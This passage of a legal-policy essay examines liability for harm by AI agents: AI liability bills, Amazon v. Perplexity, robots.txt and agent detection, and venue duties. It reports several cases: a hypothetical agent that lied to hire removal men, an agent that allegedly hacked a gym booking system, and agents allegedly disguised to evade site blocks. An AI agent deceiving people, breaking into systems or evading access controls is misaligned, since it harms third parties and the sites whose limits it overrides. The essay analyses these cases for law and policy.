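California's AB 316 is already law. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that it passed on 13 October 2025. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Leo's provider therefore could not escape liability in California by saying that the agent came up with the lie by itself. But it could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct did not cause it, or that Leo was mostly to blame. Nina would also still have to establish a duty.

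The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill also known as SB 3444, would have protected the developer of a very large model from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would generally have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

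Nina's broken hip falls far below that threshold, so the bill would not have affected her claim. Oddly, though, under the bill a careless developer could be liable when its model injured one person but immune when the same carelessness killed a hundred. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the bill had not reached a final vote when the state senate returned it to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026.

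A competing bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would have let people bring product liability claims over defective design and inadequate warnings. Illinois's new AI safety law, SB 315, adopts neither approach and takes effect in January 2027. Legal Examiner's *Illinois New AI Law Starts January 2027* explains that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so injured people must still rely on older rules such as negligence.

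U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, settling a question that divides the courts. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Deployers would also be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Individuals could sue in their own right within four years, even over harm that occurred before the act passed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says the act would override state law only where the two conflicted.

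The act would help Nina with her complaint about the agent's lie, because that complaint is about design. It would help less with her complaint that the provider ignored her letter, because a provider can still supply a well-designed product to someone who should not have it. According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill had not advanced beyond its introduction by the end of August 2026.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article on the news site Transformer. That would cover the removal men, whom the agent deceived without being told to. It would probably not cover the victim of a stalker whose agent did what he asked, so the victim would still need a duty based on notice.

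Other federal proposals are at an equally early stage. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill with a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would also override state AI laws, and if it barred state negligence claims too, victims could lose more than they gained. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Of these proposals, the CLAIM Act is aimed most directly at people in Nina's position.

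## Websites, marketplaces and workplaces as venues for AI agents

Leo's agent hired the removal men through someone else's website. That website is a venue, and Nina might ask why it accepted the booking. A bar both supplies the drinks and runs the room where people drink them, but usually one company supplies an AI agent and another runs the venue where it acts. The company running the venue may be unable to keep an agent out, a problem Amazon has faced.

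### Four kinds of venue

The operator of an ordinary website controls its pages and accounts, so it can cancel an order or lock an account, but it sees only what the agent does on the site. The removals site received a routine booking for two men, and nothing in it showed that Leo was manic or that the house was Nina's.

A marketplace that distributes agents, or add-ons that give them new abilities, resembles a gun shop more than a bar, because it may see little of what a product does after a user installs it. It can still withdraw an add-on that sends threatening messages, and it can link complaints from people who don't know each other.

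A cloud company rents out the computers on which agents run, so it can switch an agent off. That power matters most for open-weight models, which their publishers cannot withdraw. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* raises the case of a business that builds an agent on an open model in the cloud, and whose agent then harms another company. The cloud company is one of several that might have to pay. But it may not know what its customer's software is doing, and switching off the computers might also stop other systems the customer runs on them, such as payroll.

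Employers and event organisers admit agents to spaces that are closed to the public. An employer issues the accounts, so it can require staff to register their agents and limit each agent to particular files. The organiser of an online meeting can remove a note-taking agent from the call. Unlike most websites, employers and organisers often know the user personally.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

In 2025, the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. If a user asks it to find an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the pages in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant works inside the user's Amazon account, with the user's permission.

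Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. According to PPC Land, Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the Comet Assistant identified itself to get round the block.

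Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction. She held that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the agent and the customer's permission could not replace Amazon's, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. The loss included the hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to block Comet. The appeals court soon paused her order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

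On 4 August the appeals court threw out the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) held that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. He adopted a technical explanation from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity: only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers get their screenshots from the user's computer. The act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who gained access.

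Smith also worried that, under Amazon's reading of the act, a customer who used the Assistant to shop might have been guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime. The act is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. Smith found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Part of that evidence was that the Assistant might not choose the best price.

The ruling is narrow. In 2016 the same court had held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Smith distinguished that case partly because the judges had assumed there was access without discussing the question. The outcome now depends largely on whose computer connects to the site, so a provider whose agent logs in from the provider's own servers would have a weaker defence. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing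 Amazon*, Eric Goldman, whose law blog published McCarthy (2026), compares the case with one that Ticketmaster won in 2007 against a company that, as Goldman understands it, gave ticket brokers automated buying software and relayed their requests through its own network addresses. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider helps its users, without a clear line between helping and acting.

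Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In the complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, Amazon is disputing the fact on which the ruling depends.

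Nobody in this case claims that an agent injured an outsider, but the case matters to people like Nina for two reasons. First, a court can hardly blame a venue for admitting an agent that the law does not let it exclude. Second, providers may quote Smith's conclusion that the user, not the provider, entered the site. That conclusion should help them little in a negligence case, because Smith said expressly that the court had not decided whether Perplexity could avoid tort claims over what the Assistant does.

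### How a site can refuse agents

Amazon can still use its terms of service to control access, as Smith noted. Breaking such terms is not in itself hacking. The Supreme Court warned in 2021 that treating it as hacking would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity" (quoted by the privacy association IAPP). But a site can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, or sue for breach of contract. Few shops want to sue their customers, so Amazon mainly targets the companies that make the agents.

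On 20 September Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking terms they had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and seems to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could not see users' passwords.

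A site can also post a robots.txt file, which lists the automated visitors it does not want and the pages they should avoid. The format dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that the file cannot stop a visitor that ignores it. The file also often contradicts the site's terms of use, so even an agent trying to comply may not know what the owner wants.

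AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to agents. The file was meant for crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, but an agent may fetch a single page because one person asked for it. OpenAI says robots.txt "may not apply" to such visits. Anthropic says its bots respect the file and makes no exception for these visits, and xAI's documentation does not address the point, according to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026). The disagreement is becoming more important because user-triggered crawling is growing. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that it increased more than fifteenfold during 2025.

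A robots.txt file can ask bots to stay out of a website but cannot force them to. Kim and colleagues put these files on their own servers and found that compliance varied by type of bot, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites used robots.txt to disallow at least one AI agent, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. An assistant that complied with every request could therefore find it easier to read misinformation sites than reputable ones, although the study did not test whether this affects what AI systems tell people.

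A site cannot block AI agents just by posting a notice, because it has to recognise them. The simplest clue is the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or bot sends to identify itself. Comet's Assistant did not send one that identified it as an agent. A stronger method is for the agent's operator to sign each request cryptographically, which stops impostors from posing as an approved agent. However, this does not reveal an agent that sends no signature and behaves like an ordinary browser.

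Websites can detect some AI agents. Fayolle (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to websites built to record their visits. Some got past every anti-bot measure in the test, but combining clues from the network connection, the web requests and the browser distinguished each agent from humans and from the other five. Attempts at disguise often made an agent easier to spot. These results are encouraging for a large site with its own security team, but six agents are a small sample and their makers can adapt.

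Even a small error rate can also block many people at a busy site. Suppose a shop has a million visits a day, 2% of them from agents, and its detector catches 95% of the agents but mistakes 0.5% of people for agents. If the shop blocked every visitor the detector flagged, it would block 19,000 agents and 4,900 people a day, so about one blocked visitor in five would be human.

A website operator that wants to allow some agents can offer them an application programming interface (API), a fixed menu of requests that the site's software will accept. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that APIs can prevent much misbehaviour. For example, a removals firm's API might let an agent ask for a quote but require a phone call before anyone drives to the house. This limit works only if the agent cannot bypass it by using the ordinary web page as a person would.

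### Four carry bans, applied to agents

A legislature could ban agents from a class of sites, as Texas bans guns from bars. Sites that sell people's home addresses would be a sensible place to start. Like the Texas rule, the ban would also restrict harmless users, such as a solicitor tracing a witness. If the sites had to enforce it, they would need to detect agents. The law could instead require providers to keep their agents off a list of sites. This could work even where a site cannot tell an agent from a person, because a provider knows when its own software is running. It would do little to stop a stalker who runs an open model on their own computer.

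The second design, a posted refusal, already exists online as terms of use and robots.txt. Wisconsin is more specific about no-guns signs, setting out how large they must be and what happens to people who ignore them. A law for agents could recognise one machine-readable notice, with separate settings for reading, buying and posting, and penalise providers whose agents disobey it. A site that could not detect agents would still rely on them to obey the notice, much as a café relies on people with concealed pistols to obey its sign. However, each provider decides how all its agents treat the notice, so a regulator could test a few dozen companies instead of watching every visitor.

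A default rule like Hawaii's would treat a site that states no policy as closed, but the web has mostly treated such sites as open. In a case about LinkedIn, the same appeals court called the absence of limits on access a "defining feature of public websites", according to IAPP. Private companies are already changing this default. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, one large network now blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements on new sites, unless the owner decides otherwise.

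The best default probably depends on what the agent is there to do. Most shopkeepers who have never considered agents would presumably welcome a sale. Far fewer people who run a village forum would want software posting there or privately messaging members, which is also how an agent can most easily hurt a third party. Where the owner has stated no rule, the default could reasonably allow agents to read and buy but not to contact strangers. However, an agent that passes for a person can ignore that default as easily as it can ignore a posted notice.

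A ban on using an agent while drunk or manic would match the danger most closely, but a website could not enforce it, because even a perfect agent detector would reveal nothing about the person who sent the agent. The agent's provider could tell the website what it knows, but then a shoe shop would learn that a customer is having a manic episode. It would be much better for the provider to pause the agent. An employer is in a stronger position than a website, because a manager who can see that a colleague is drunk can suspend his agent's permissions for the day, just as she would take away his forklift keys.

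A venue that cannot recognise agents can also set rules that apply to all users. A ticket seller can limit each buyer to four seats, and a removals firm can forbid its crews from forcing doors open. The removals firm's rule would have protected Nina whether Leo, his agent or a burglar had made the booking.

### When a venue should answer to third parties

The removals site should not be liable to Nina for accepting an ordinary booking. But if she had phoned on the morning of the job to say that she owned the house and had hired nobody, the site could have cancelled or delayed the job with little trouble while someone checked. If it had sent the men anyway, it would have helped create the risk, which is usually enough for a duty of care.

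This suggests that a venue should be liable only after it has notice of a particular harmful agent or task, and only for failing to do something within its control. A marketplace with several credible complaints about an add-on should stop offering it while it investigates. A cloud company that learns that one customer's agent is breaking into other companies' systems should contact the customer, and suspend the agent if the attack continues. Ignoring a credible warning is a choice that can contribute to harm, and Lior, who proposes a narrow duty for AI companies to warn or protect, told Axios that companies that host models may deserve a share of liability when their choices do.

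Existing law would make some of these claims difficult. If an agent posts threats on a social network, Section 230 will probably protect the network, as it protected Grindr, because someone else supplied the words. A cloud company would cite *Taamneh* and *Cox* to argue that continuing to serve a known wrongdoer does not make it an accomplice. Neither defense would help the removals site much, because Nina would be complaining about the men it sent.

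Profit is a weaker reason for liability than notice, because nearly every commercial site profits from its visitors. If profit alone were enough, a shop would be liable for an agent it had reasonably mistaken for a customer. But a marketplace that takes a commission every time someone uses an add-on has the same incentive as a bar to overlook trouble, so it is fair to expect it to test add-ons before listing them.

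Exempting every venue from liability would protect careless venues as well as unlucky ones. A respectable argument for the exemption is that the user and the provider are already potential defendants and know more about the danger. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took another customer's place. The gym was also a victim, and blaming it for a clever intrusion would be unfair, but much less so if someone had told it about the weakness a month earlier.

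A site also should not become liable just because it banned agents and one used the site anyway. That liability would give site owners a reason not to ban agents, just as Wisconsin's immunity gives businesses a reason not to ban guns.

### Rivals, reporters and disabled customers

Amazon has its own AI shopping tools, so it has a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents out. Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon wants to stifle competition and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Before the appeal ruling, lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz similarly argued that letting platforms veto agents could restrict consumers' choices and protect the platforms' advertising revenue (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026). Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and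 OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

Amazon replies that food delivery apps operate openly and respect restaurants' decisions not to take part, and that shopping agents should do the same. Its chief executive has said that outside agents often get prices and delivery estimates wrong, though he expects to find ways to work with them, according to Customer Experience Dive. These complaints may be sincere, but a broad duty to protect third parties would give any dominant site an excuse to shut out competitors. Limiting the duty to cases of specific notice would make that excuse less plausible, because the site would have to point to something a particular agent did. The site should also have to hold its own agents to the same rules.

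Goldman argues that site owners need to be able to repel hostile software but tend to claim more power than they need. If every site can set legally binding conditions on browsing, ordinary users may unknowingly break them. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) warns that Amazon's reading of the computer crime laws would also discourage journalism and research in the public interest. A reporter might, for instance, use an agent to check whether a shop charges some customers more than others.

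Disabled people could lose the most if websites exclude agents. Someone who is blind, or who cannot use a mouse, may depend on an agent to buy groceries from a badly designed site. This customer cannot shop without the agent, whereas a gun owner can leave his pistol in the car and go into the bar. A detector that flags unusual clicking patterns might also block someone using older assistive software. The site could make an exception for disabled customers, but it would have to ask them for proof. It would be simpler to admit any agent that identifies itself and acts for a customer with an account, and to exclude it only if it misbehaves.
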